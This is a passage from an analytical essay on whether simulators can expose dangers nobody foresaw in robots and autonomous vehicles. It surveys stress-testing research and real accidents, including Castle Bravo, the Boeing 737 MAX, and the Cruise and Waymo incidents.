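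If a simulator leaves something out, D is zero on every attempt to find it there, and so is the sum. This repeats the zero-probability argument, but the model also shows why dangers are harder to discover than opportunities. Halpern and colleagues assume that exploring never changes the state, so a failed search loses at most some time or reward. A robot in a real house can't explore this way, because to discover by experiment what a wet mop does in an outlet, it has to put one there. Halpern and colleagues also say that unknown states cause no major problems, since known actions will eventually lead to them. Those actions can reach such a state in the real world, where the first visit may be the catastrophe, but not in a simulator that doesn't contain it.

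In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, Innes and Lascarides (2019) let an expert tell an agent about factors it is unaware of. In their example, an agent prescribes a drug and a senior pharmacologist objects because the patient has a newly discovered genetic trait that makes the drug harmful. Until then, the agent doesn't know the trait exists, so it can't check for it. Innes and Lascarides guarantee that their agent will end up behaving almost optimally if the expert knows the true decision process completely and never makes a mistake. Consulting such an expert could solve the problem of known dangers that the simulator's builders left out, but no expert can point out a danger that nobody has thought of.

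### Objections to the sandbox

Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, calls training in a sandbox, an isolated practice environment, the most straightforward approach to safe exploration, but raises three objections. A simulation never models every relevant feature of the world, so some policies that succeed in it will fail outside, perhaps very harmfully. Designers also want a system to keep learning after release, which means trying actions that don't look best, and some of those could be catastrophic. Finally, once a system learns from the world, its designers have less control over what it learns; Barrington cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned racism from its conversations with people.

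Only the objection about missing features directly concerns what a simulator contains. The need to keep learning makes that objection more serious, since an agent that keeps exploring after release is likely to reach situations the simulator didn't cover.

Barrington proposes giving the system absolute constraints. It would rank actions by their expected violation of its duties, such as the duty not to kill, and use other benefits only to break ties. Since almost everything carries some risk of killing someone, Barrington rounds the expected violation so that small enough risks count as zero. This would let designers forbid killing without listing all the ways it might happen.

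However, the agent still has to predict which actions might kill. If it learned only in a house where outlets are harmless, its expected violation from mopping one is zero even before any rounding. Designers could forbid the action itself, for example by telling the agent never to push anything wet into a wall. That would work even if the agent's predictions were wrong, but only designers who had thought of outlets would write such a rule.

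### Whether the argument proves too much

Defenders of simulators reply that test drivers, safety engineers and government inspectors also miss dangers nobody has thought of. If missing such dangers discredits simulators, it seems to discredit every other method too.

Real tests do miss things, but usually for a different reason. *Experiments versus models* (Morgan, 2005) compares laboratory experiments in economics with mathematical models. Morgan argued that both can surprise a researcher, but only an experiment can "confound", meaning produce a result that existing theory cannot explain. A model's builder sets its limits, so even an unexpected result can be traced back to what went into it. People in an economics experiment can do things that no theory allows for. For example, they kept cooperating in prisoner's dilemma games, and economists came to treat such patterns as real behaviour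 that needed explaining. Similarly, a real test house has working electricity whether or not its builders have thought about it. A short circuit there may be unlikely, but it is possible, so more testing makes it more likely to turn up.

Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, denies that experiments have any general advantage over simulations, including in their power to surprise. She discusses Richard Lenski's experiment, which has followed twelve populations of evolving bacteria since 1988. Researchers have used it to draw conclusions about mutation rates in other bacteria and about sudden changes in the fossil record, a much more distant subject. How much researchers can learn from an experiment depends on what it is supposed to represent. A robot would learn no more about outlets in a real test house without them than in a simulated house without them. But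 Parke accepts that physical tests are often the better choice when researchers know very little about their subject. She would trust a trial of a new drug combination on mice or volunteers over a computer simulation of the human body. Dangers that nobody has thought of are an extreme case of knowing very little.

Real tests can cause a catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, regard avoiding catastrophe as hopeless for an agent that can learn only by trying actions, since any untried action might turn out wonderfully or disastrously. They argue that training entirely in a controlled laboratory would not be enough, because a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet new situations after release. So they give the agent a mentor, who can show it what to do in the current situation. They also assume that an action the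 mentor would take in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with this help, an agent must in general either keep asking or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn by standard methods, the agent can eventually avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) obtain a similar result for agents whose actions permanently change their surroundings.

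These results measure the agent against its mentor, so it may still make the mentor's mistakes. But a mentor can also pass on knowledge they couldn't list. A professional cleaner may keep wet mops away from walls out of habit, without thinking about conduction. Cohen and Hutter make the related point that a mentor watching an agent may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if we would trust the same person never to stumble into it. Human habits form in a world with electricity, so they can contain information about dangers that people couldn't name. The zero-probability argument therefore counts much more against relying on a simulator alone than against human judgement.

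### Unforeseen dangers that a simulator can contain

The sceptics' argument is weakest where it moves from "nobody foresaw it" to "it cannot happen in the simulator". The zero-probability argument covers only unmodelled hazards, so to conclude that a simulator holds only the dangers its builders knew, sceptics would also have to show that every unforeseen danger is unmodelled. The flooded extension lead is a counterexample, because it can occur in a simulated house whose builders never imagined it. Morgan's account also allows for such cases, since she accepts that a model's limits may be opaque to its builder.

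A simulator still contains only the consequences of mechanisms that its builders put in or that it learned from recordings. How restrictive this weaker claim is depends on how the simulator works. A driving simulator that picks hazards from a list of scripted events will contain few accidents that aren't on the list. A physics engine can produce many accidents that nobody scripted, because its general rules apply to every object.

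Sceptics can still answer that an accident caused by a combination of mechanisms can occur in a simulator only if the simulator includes all of them. Suppose each mechanism has a 90 percent chance of being included, independently of the others. There is then a 59 percent chance that an accident needing five mechanisms is possible in the simulator, and a 35 percent chance for one needing ten. These figures are invented, but simulators do leave out such mechanisms. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* names the simplification of complex phenomena as a major cause of the sim-to-real gap, and designers have an obvious reason to simplify a detail that looks irrelevant by itself. Even when every mechanism is present, a person, an agent or an automated search still has to find the dangerous combination among the harmless ones.

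## The case that simulators can reveal dangers nobody foresaw

People who expect simulators to surprise their designers point first to the number of possible combinations. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) models a factory worker who brings parts to a robot arm while a robot cart takes the finished ones away. The worker performs six actions in a row, each of which can be walking to the other station, picking up a part, putting one down or waiting, so there are 4⁶, or 4,096, possible sequences. Allowing just five values each for the worker's walking speed and the two coordinates of where the part lands raises the total to 512,000. The designers specified only four actions and three numbers, but they could not have examined every behaviour that results.

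An automated search can check many more simulated runs than a person can, and it can concentrate on those moving towards an accident. It might find the flooded extension lead in the simulated house before a robot causes the same hazard in a real one.

### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the search for accidents as a reinforcement-learning problem. The machine under test behaves as usual, while a learning agent controls disturbances in the machine's surroundings, such as the wind or the movements of other vehicles. At each step the agent chooses a disturbance and the simulator computes what happens next. The simulator also returns the disturbance's probability, whether a failure has occurred and how close the run came to one.

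Rewarding the agent only for failures would produce many useless ones, because an oncoming car can always swerve into yours at the last moment. So the agent also earns more for plausible disturbances. Its total reward for a run is

Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) + R_E if the run ends in failure, or

Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) − d if it does not,

where p(xₜ | sₜ) is the probability of disturbance xₜ in state sₜ, R_E is a fixed bonus and d is the distance by which the run missed a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failure with the highest score is also the likeliest.

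Suppose R_E is zero and two runs each end in a collision after three disturbances. If each disturbance has a probability of 1 in 10 in the first run and 1 in 100 in the second, the runs score −6.9 and −13.8, so the more plausible collision scores higher. A run that misses by 2,000 feet scores below −2,000. A miss by 500 feet scores much higher than that, so the agent is rewarded for getting closer even before it has caused any collision.

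The agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. It starts with random disturbances and keeps an average score for each opening sequence. It then returns more often to the ones that scored well, while occasionally trying those it has neglected. At the end it reports the best run it found. The method doesn't require access to the inner workings of the machine under test. Lee and colleagues had only a compiled program whose memory they could not inspect, so they let the agent choose the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the agent can return to any earlier moment by replaying them.

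### Near-collisions between aircraft

The compiled program was a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Lee and colleagues tested it for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They counted a failure whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The researchers searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated runs for each, and found near-collisions in 18. They also found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. Plain random sampling found none in two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time. The researchers started from positions that were likely to lead to a conflict, so the 18 percent is not an estimate of the risk of flying.

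Most of the near-collisions had several causes. In one, the system issued a climb instruction to a simulated pilot, who responded after five seconds, the delay built into the model. During those seconds the two aircraft crossed in altitude, so the pilot started climbing from below the other aircraft. The delay was normal, and crossing in altitude is not dangerous in itself.

The most important discovery concerned three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, with messages that settle which of the two will climb and which will descend. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they pass above and below it. The search found encounters in which all three aircraft received conflicting messages. The system then gave all three the same climb rate, so they drew closer without gaining any vertical separation. Each pair of messages follows the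 rules, and the danger appears only when three pairs interact. The search found this flaw without any hint, which is impressive, but the flaw was new only to the testers. When they reported it, the developers already knew of it and were working on it.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and rewarded the agent for near-collisions that happened with only one of them. In 2,700 encounters, the search found 28 runs in which only ACAS X failed. When they reversed the roles, it found 39 in which only TCAS failed. Some of the 28 stemmed from a deliberate choice to have ACAS X give its warnings later, which avoids unnecessary alarms but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. The results became part of the safety case for ACAS X, which the standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018.

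The simulated sensors had no noise, and the pilots always obeyed an instruction after the delay, so no search of this simulator could find a collision caused by a pilot who ignored the system. A better search, like more tests, raises only the catch rate.

Even the catch rate may rise less than hoped. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, point out that searches of this kind can miss rare failures and tend to keep exploiting a failure they have already found. Their remedy lowers the reward along a route once the agent knows it well, so that the agent looks elsewhere. They demonstrated it in a four-by-four grid world, which is far simpler than an aircraft.

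### Simulated workers

Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2020), in *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems*, applied the same tree search to a virtual person in an industrial robot cell. The person made eight moves per run, each one of 30 combinations of walking, turning and leaning, which allows about 656 billion sequences. The researchers dropped the reward for plausibility because they wanted to find hazards, however unlikely.

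They planted a different safety flaw in each of three versions of the cell. In one version they removed part of a fence, so a worker could lean around the rest and touch the moving robot. They gave the search 200 runs to find each flaw and repeated the test ten times per version. Random movements exposed the flaw in 14 of the 30 attempts, while two variants of the tree search exposed it in 28 and 29.

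The later study of the worker with the parts used a different method. A program first discarded impossible sequences, such as putting down a part before picking one up, leaving 266 of the 4,096. It ranked these by how many slips (actions added, skipped, replaced or swapped) separated them from the correct routine, then simulated them in that order with normal movements. Finally, it took the sequences that had come closest to an accident and varied the walking speed and the part's position to make them worse.

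Over 500 simulated runs, this search found an average of 34 hazardous behaviors, compared with 26.7 for a random search of the same 266 sequences. Over 300 runs, it found 16.9 and the random search found 17.2, so the guidance helped only in the longer search.

Huck and colleagues had planted the flaws in this workplace too. That is a sensible way to test a search, because the experimenters know what it should find, but it can't show that the search would find a flaw nobody had thought of. The weeding robot is better evidence, because its simulated fields revealed a real problem with its turning space that the field testers had missed.

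The simulated worker also never strayed from the expected walking path. Huck and colleagues say a model this simple might fail to show real hazards, and they present their method as an addition to existing safety analysis.

### Searching without a definition of failure

All of these searches need a definition of failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) makes choosing a safety property the first step in the process. This is easy for aircraft, since nobody disputes that they shouldn't collide. Such a definition specifies the accident but not the events that lead to it. If the cleaning robot's designers define failure as hitting a person or falling downstairs, a search won't target electrical fires.

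*Finding Unknown Unknowns using Cyber-Physical System Simulators (Extended Report)* (Wehbe and Bak, 2025) describes a method of searching for rare behaviour. It requires a simulator that reports which of several distinct modes the machine is in, such as the gear a car is using, so that each run yields a sequence of modes. The method searches for as many different sequences as possible within a fixed number of runs, and an engineer looks through the rare ones. Wehbe and Bak hypothesise that these will often be the most interesting, though they accept that many will be harmless.

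To save effort, the search assumes that if two input settings produce the same sequence, so does every setting on the straight line between them. Several settings with the same result therefore mark out a region, which the search then skips. The more successful of the two versions always picks a setting as far as possible from all the regions found so far.

Wehbe and Bak tried this on four kinds of system: an artificial space divided into 100 regions, an object moving across a grid whose cells push it in different directions, a gear sleeve that may bounce off the teeth several times before it engages, and a car with an automatic transmission. The table compares the average number of simulations that the two kinds of search needed to find the same number of behaviours.

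| System | Distinct behaviours found | Simulations with the guided search | Simulations with random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial regions (5 inputs) | 69 | 1,000 | 354,346 |
| Moving object (one of 16 grids) | 57 | 2,000 | 72,134 |
| Gear sleeve | 30 | 516 | 4,358 |
| Automatic transmission | 17 | 232 | 531 |

The very large gain in the top row comes from a system built to satisfy the method's assumption. Across all 16 grids, the average gain was about sixfold. Wehbe and Bak say the assumption is unlikely to be strictly true of real machines. Where it fails, the search can miss a small patch of dangerous settings surrounded by ordinary ones, so they suggest occasionally sampling inside the regions as a safeguard.

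The transmission test also relied on more prior knowledge than the others. Its "modes" were the results of 13 pass-or-fail safety rules, so someone had already specified what the car should not do. The other systems needed no such rules, but their results count different behaviours rather than dangers.

A search of this kind could find a run in which the power went off while the cleaning robot was mopping, even if nobody had called that a failure. But the simulator's modes would have to include the state of the power supply. If the only modes were "mopping", "charging" and "stuck", a run with a short circuit would look like any other.

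*Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (Innes, Ireland and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to search for situations that break designers' assumptions. Its example is a device that locks a car's doors while the car is moving and detects movement by whether the wheels are turning. The researchers write the design as a set of logical statements and work out which broken assumptions would leave the doors unlocked in a moving car. One possibility is that the car moves while its wheels aren't turning. They then use a driving simulator, which models things like tyre friction, to look for conditions in which this happens. The work is at an early stage, and the method can test only assumptions that somebody has noticed.

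### Simulators learned from recordings

Searching a simulator can't reveal a hazard whose mechanism the simulator lacks. But a simulator trained on recordings may contain mechanisms its builders didn't know about, because it can learn regularities that nobody has noticed. If enough videos show sparks when water reaches an outlet, a model trained on them may produce sparks in a simulated kitchen, even if its builders never thought about electricity.

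The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) describes a simulator of this kind, the Waymo World Model. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a very large collection of videos to generate scenes that respond to a user's actions. Waymo trained it further to produce the images and laser measurements its cars' sensors would record. Engineers can change what the car does, rearrange the road and the traffic, or describe a scene in words. They have generated a tornado, an elephant on the road and a flooded street with floating furniture.

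Waymo says that most driving simulators learn only from a company's own recordings, whereas Genie's wider training lets it simulate situations that no Waymo car has met. That would let it model some hazards that were previously unmodelled. An engineer who asks for an elephant has already thought of that hazard, but has not foreseen what the car will do when it meets one or what else the model will add to the scene.

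Waymo's announcement shows many such scenes but gives no figures on how well they match real roads. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Raquel Urtasun, the founder of Waabi, another company developing self-driving vehicles, reports a "realism score" of 99.7 percent for its simulator. Waabi measures realism by recreating real situations in the simulator, matching the road users, their movements, the weather and the light, and comparing how the vehicle drives in the simulation and in reality. This is a stricter test than comparing averages. But every simulated situation needs a real counterpart, so the score doesn't measure how accurate the simulator is about things that have never happened to one of Waabi's vehicles.

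Later work has also used generated worlds. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) argues that simulators that reconstruct a recorded drive depend on what the cameras captured and struggle with new scenes. OmniDreams instead generates each new image in response to the car's latest action, and NVIDIA shows one of its own driving models steering through a street that the simulator generated.

### Checking a video model against real robots

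The most detailed comparison with reality comes from robot arms. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) adapts Veo 2, Google DeepMind's video generator, to predict what a two-armed robot's cameras would see. The model receives the current images and the robot's planned movements and generates the next images. The robot's policy responds to the new images, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge whether the robot completed its task.

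The researchers compared these predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real robots, using eight versions of the policy and five tasks, such as putting grapes in a box. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately under familiar conditions. It also underestimated success rates, a safer error than the overestimates in SO-101 Bench.

They then used an image editor to add soft toys to the scenes, lay a coloured cloth on the table or replace the object the robot had to move, and made the same changes on a real table. For the best policy, the simulator predicted that the toys would matter least, the cloth more and an unfamiliar object most, and the real trials produced the same order. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, although a correlation over so few conditions is imprecise. The videos also showed why the robot failed with unfamiliar objects. When told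 to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana, which was familiar from training.

In the last experiment, the researchers looked for dangerous behaviour. They used a language model to help select scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous instruction. In one simulated scene, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and touched a human hand on its way to the block. In another, it closed a laptop on a pair of scissors. When they rebuilt these scenes with real props, the real robot did the same things.

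This is good evidence that a learned simulator can predict an accident that has not yet happened, but weaker evidence of how often it does so. The researchers describe examples in which simulation and reality agreed, but they don't report how many predicted dangers were false or how many real ones the simulator missed. They also selected scenes that already contained a hazard, so the simulator revealed only that this robot would mishandle it.

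### Traces, and someone to recognise them

A learned simulator can reproduce an unmodelled hazard only if the hazard left some trace in its training data. The internet probably contains plenty of traces of common accidents, but none of a fault in a machine that nobody has built yet, unless the fault resembles something older. Companies also choose which data to train on. Choromanski and colleagues mention that Google filtered Veo's training videos to remove unsafe content. They don't say whether this removed recordings of accidents, but a filter that did would make the model worse at predicting them.

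Learned simulators also produce impossible events. In one of the Veo videos, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. Nobody foresaw that either, so a surprise in such a simulator may be a discovery or a mistake, and telling which requires outside evidence. Language models used as simulators have a similar problem.

Someone also has to recognise the harm. The simulated laptop didn't need to crack for the experiment to work, because a person watching the video knew that scissors could damage the screen. Human judges can therefore catch unscored harms that a program checking only whether the laptop is closed would record as successes. But people can watch only so many videos. Choromanski and colleagues plan to have AI models do the scoring, and those models would have to detect harms that nobody had listed for them.

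Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of AI in physical machines, told Axios that even the best simulators can't anticipate every random hazard. He also worries about using one AI system to train another, and asks, "Where's the ground truth?" Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, is harsher, calling it "the ultimate in hubris" to use simulated data both to build such models and to validate them.

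Waymo replied that over 127 million miles without a human driver, its cars had a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries or worse as human drivers would have had. That is strong evidence that the cars are safe, but it doesn't show how much of their safety comes from the simulator rather than from real driving and everything else Waymo does. Urtasun accepts part of the criticism and says companies should have to prove their simulators are realistic.

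Choromanski and colleagues reply more directly that the alternative to simulation is often no test at all. Nobody can responsibly put hundreds of human hands in front of a robot to see whether it hits them. They recommend searching widely in simulation, then checking carefully on a small scale with real hardware. They expect more training data to reduce the remaining errors.

This procedure works well for false alarms, because a real test can show that a predicted danger doesn't exist. It works less well for false confidence if the testers check only the dangers the simulator predicted. Fremont and colleagues found their near miss with the dummy only because they also ran track tests of scenarios that had been safe in simulation.

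## Whether the failures that simulators miss are the worst ones

Counting accidents gives a dented bumper the same weight as a death. Suppose a simulator prevents 950 of the 1,000 accidents that a fleet of robots would have in a year. If the other 50 are no worse than average, it also prevents 95 percent of the harm. If each of the 50 does 19 times as much harm as a prevented accident, half the harm remains, and if each does 100 times as much, 84 percent remains.

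People who favour rough simulators expect the accidents they miss to be fairly ordinary. The autopilot bug records support this, since dangerous bugs there were about as easy to trigger as the rest. Designers also have a reason to model the dangers they think are worst first. Sceptics reply that designers usually protect a machine against any single failure, so a disaster tends to require several failures at once, and a simulator is more likely to lack at least one of them.

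### Two lists of surprises

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer, has made the best-known argument that testing can leave most of the risk in place. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a 2018 talk at a NASA workshop, he compared two imaginary lists of surprises that would make a self-driving car unsafe. The short list has 100 kinds of surprise, and a car meets each kind once every 100 million miles on average. The long list has 100,000 kinds, each met once every 100 billion miles on average. With either list, the car meets an unsafe surprise about once every million miles, so the two cars start out equally dangerous.

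Suppose the company drives a billion test miles and fixes every problem it meets. With the short list, it meets each kind of surprise about ten times and can fix them all. With the long list, it also meets about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all of them are different, and they make up only 1 percent of the list. Fixing them increases the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million on average.

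If a kind of surprise occurs once every M miles on average, the chance of not meeting it in t miles is e^(−t/M). Every kind on a list is equally common, so this is also the expected share of the risk that remains after the fixes.

| Test miles | Risk left with 100 kinds | Risk left with 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 37% | 99.9% |
| 1 billion | 0.005% | 99% |
| 10 billion | practically none | 90% |
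| 100 billion | practically none | 37% |

Halving the risk from the long list would take about 69 billion miles. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares this to learning about a lottery from a million tickets. The odds of a grand prize are about 1 in 292 million, so the sample would almost certainly not include one. Someone who relied on it would conclude that grand prizes don't exist.

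A simulator can cover billions of miles cheaply, and it can reveal failures that nobody had specified. The search of the aircraft collision-avoidance system, for example, found a dangerous three-aircraft encounter this way. Koopman's talk therefore goes too far in saying that simulation "only tests things you have thought of". *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) makes the point more carefully. Once engineers know about a rare event, they can repeat it in a simulator as often as they like, but even with a perfect simulator they first have to learn that the event exists and decide to include it. Learning that it exists takes as many miles of observation as it would without a simulator, although cars with human drivers can cover many of those miles.

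They also warn against running the same simulated tests and fixing bugs until the car passes. Any remaining bugs are ones that those tests can't find, so the car may still fail in situations that differ only slightly from the tested ones. Software testers call this the pesticide paradox, after the insects that survive repeated spraying.

### Whether the long list is real

Koopman's arithmetic is correct, but the lists are invented. One slide in the talk labels the real world a "heavy tail distribution", with a question mark after the label. The term means that very rare events together carry much of the risk.

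The argument also depends on each fix removing only one kind of surprise. A car that learns to brake for any solid object in its lane doesn't need separate training for sofas, elephants and fallen trees, so one fix might cover thousands of entries on the long list. Koopman accepts part of this in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), saying that generalising from recorded driving to whole classes of unusual situations will help.

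But some surprises are hard to group because they consist of ordinary things in an unusual combination. In *Edge Cases*, Koopman gives the example of a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a road worker holding the sign up, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign around. A simulator with people, poles and signs can produce both scenes, but its designers still have to notice that the two scenes require different behaviour. Fixes can also fail. Koopman cites a school district that tried without success to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses.

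A company could check roughly which list it faces by counting repeated kinds of surprise. Suppose its cars have driven 100 million miles and it has not yet fixed anything. The chance that the next surprise is of a kind the cars have already met is 63 percent with the short list and 0.1 percent with the long one. The number of repeats depends on how finely the engineers divide surprises into kinds, but a log full of repeats would be good evidence against the long list.

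Koopman's lists assign every surprise the same level of harm, so they explain how risk can survive testing but don't show that the remaining risk is worse. Sceptics rely on actual disasters as evidence that it is.

### The Castle Bravo bomb test

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists predicted an explosion of 6 to 7 megatons, but it was 15. The fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

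According to the usual explanation, this is a clear case of a missing mechanism. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers supposedly left the reactions of one, lithium-7, out of their calculations. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about attempts to stop the Large Hadron Collider, repeats this account and asks whether the physicists' safety argument could be flawed in the same way.

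Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say that the explanation is false. They work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Scientists knew so little about lithium-7 that between March and July 1954, their estimate of how readily it produces tritium, a fusion fuel, rose more than sixfold. But modern Los Alamos calculations show that lithium-7 added little to the explosion, and scientists at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, got similar results with their own programs. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other error, perhaps in how the original calculations described the bomb's materials, and think the real cause may never be fully understood.

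The size of the explosion was also not the main reason people were hurt. *Castle Bravo*, a US government history of the test (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), reports that the designers had calculated beforehand that the yield might reach 15 megatons. The organisers based their safety measures for people on the highest possible yield. Their serious mistake was in a separate calculation of where the radioactive debris would land.

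The planners of Castle Bravo had only one comparable explosion to learn from, a 10.4-megaton test in 1952. Scientists could account for only about 5 percent of the debris from that test, and the rest seemed to have stayed in the stratosphere. The planners therefore assumed that the dangerous fallout would come from a column of debris 15 miles wide that stopped at the base of the stratosphere. They knew this was uncertain and added safety margins. They allowed for 12 hours of fallout instead of 6, included particles down to 70 micrometres across instead of 100, and widened the danger zone by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10.

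The top of the cloud spread to about 100 miles across, and coarse particles of coral fell out of it quickly. Fallout reached Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, within five hours, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet show that extending the edges of the danger zone by about 40 miles, to allow for the wider cloud, would have brought both Rongelap and nearby Rongerik Atoll inside it. The planners' safety margins didn't help enough because they adjusted the numbers in a model that assumed the wrong source of fallout.

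Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the islands would have been in trouble even at the predicted yield, because a 7-megaton test the following month also produced a very large cloud. But that cloud was 45 miles wide after ten minutes, compared with 75 miles for Castle Bravo's, so a smaller explosion would probably have done less harm.

The planners met two of the three requirements for learning from a simulated accident. They represented the dangerous outcome, since their maps showed the islands, and they counted radiation as harm. They failed the third because they got the path from the explosion to the islands wrong. They had considered that debris might fall from the stratosphere, and in July 1953 a critic of the project's weather report had pointed to signs of this in the 1952 test. But they calculated that such particles would take more than 12 hours to land and would by then be too weak and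 scattered to matter.

### Boeing's simulator tests

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases, a sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air, so a program called MCAS repeatedly adjusted the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

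Boeing had used a simulator to test how pilots would handle this. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the tests. The testers moved the simulated stabilizer directly, as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots could see a cockpit wheel turning and the nose dropping, and they felt the control column become harder to hold.

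The testers did not simulate the sensor failure, so they left out its effects other than triggering MCAS. In the real aircraft, the failure also made the control column shake, which warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing told the investigators that it wanted to study how pilots responded to MCAS regardless of what had set it off.

Boeing then assumed, in line with official guidance, that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and follow the standard procedure for a runaway stabilizer. It rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The pilots in the two crashes didn't respond as Boeing had assumed, and neither did the crew of an earlier flight with the same fault, though they eventually turned off the stabilizer's motor and landed safely.

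This was another failure to reproduce the path to the accident, but it may not have been a limitation of the simulator, since the NTSB describes a choice about what to test. If Boeing's simulator could produce the alerts, it could have shown the accident. Dana Schulze, the NTSB's director of aviation safety, called this "the actual scenario that never got evaluated in the simulator", according to the Daily Herald. A fuller test might not have changed Boeing's mind, since one of the three real crews did cope, but it would have given pilots in the simulator the problem that those crews later faced.

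Boeing could have foreseen the omission. Federal rules already required cockpit alerts to be easy to understand even when several appear together. A 2002 joint study by regulators and the industry had called for better ways to include human responses in safety assessments. French investigators of the 2009 Air France crash in the Atlantic had found that a series of failure messages did not help the crew work out what was wrong.

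### The pedestrian under the robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car hit her and ran over her before it stopped. It then drove about 20 feet to reach the side of the road, with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

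The engineering firm Exponent investigated the cause. It found that the car had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle before the crash, but then classified the collision as a side impact (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). The woman had fallen out of view of the car's laser sensor (Fox Business, *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*). The software was designed to pull over after some collisions, to get the car out of traffic. The dragging therefore resulted from a manoeuvre meant to make the car safer (*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, 2024).

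These findings concern the car's software and don't establish what Cruise had simulated, but they show that the car failed to distinguish a street with a person under the car from a street without one. A simulator must likewise represent the dangerous state, and the car's failure resembles the blind spots that Ramakrishnan and colleagues studied. The problem extended beyond one car, and Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, quotes Cruise's explanation that the problem could occur when a pedestrian was low on the ground in front of the car.

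To foresee the dragging, engineers only had to consider that a car that has just hit a pedestrian might have that pedestrian underneath it. They didn't have to predict the collision itself. Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted it, and few engineers would have thought of a hit-and-run driver throwing someone in front of a robotaxi. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, notes that the woman's legs were partly visible to one of the car's cameras. Cruise could also have prevented the dragging without simulating this accident. Koopman writes that it could have made its cars wait for a remote operator's approval before moving after such a crash.

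### A city full of stalled cars

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit San Francisco, and hundreds of Waymo's driverless cars stalled and blocked traffic across the city. *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency*, a commentary based partly on an interview with Koopman, says that Waymo had not trained its cars for a citywide power cut. It doesn't describe Waymo's simulations, so the evidence about what those simulations left out is weaker than it is for the bomb test or the 737 MAX.

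Koopman regards coping with one dead traffic light as the bare minimum for a self-driving car. The problem is harder when every light goes out. If 98 percent of 1,000 cars respond correctly, 20 are still stuck, and during an emergency they may be blocking 20 different streets. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same time, unlike human drivers, whose mistakes vary. A car that cannot determine what to do can request help from remote staff, but Koopman warns in *Edge Cases* that a power cut can produce a surge of requests.

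A simulator that tests one car at a time can't represent this danger, however accurately it models dead traffic lights. A simulator with hundreds of cars might represent it and still fail to count the harm, because a stopped car hasn't hit anything. Koopman and Widen (2024) had already described how a car that stops because it can't handle a situation may reduce its own risk of a crash while blocking an ambulance or fire engine. They found that standard safety terminology mainly covers other kinds of loss.

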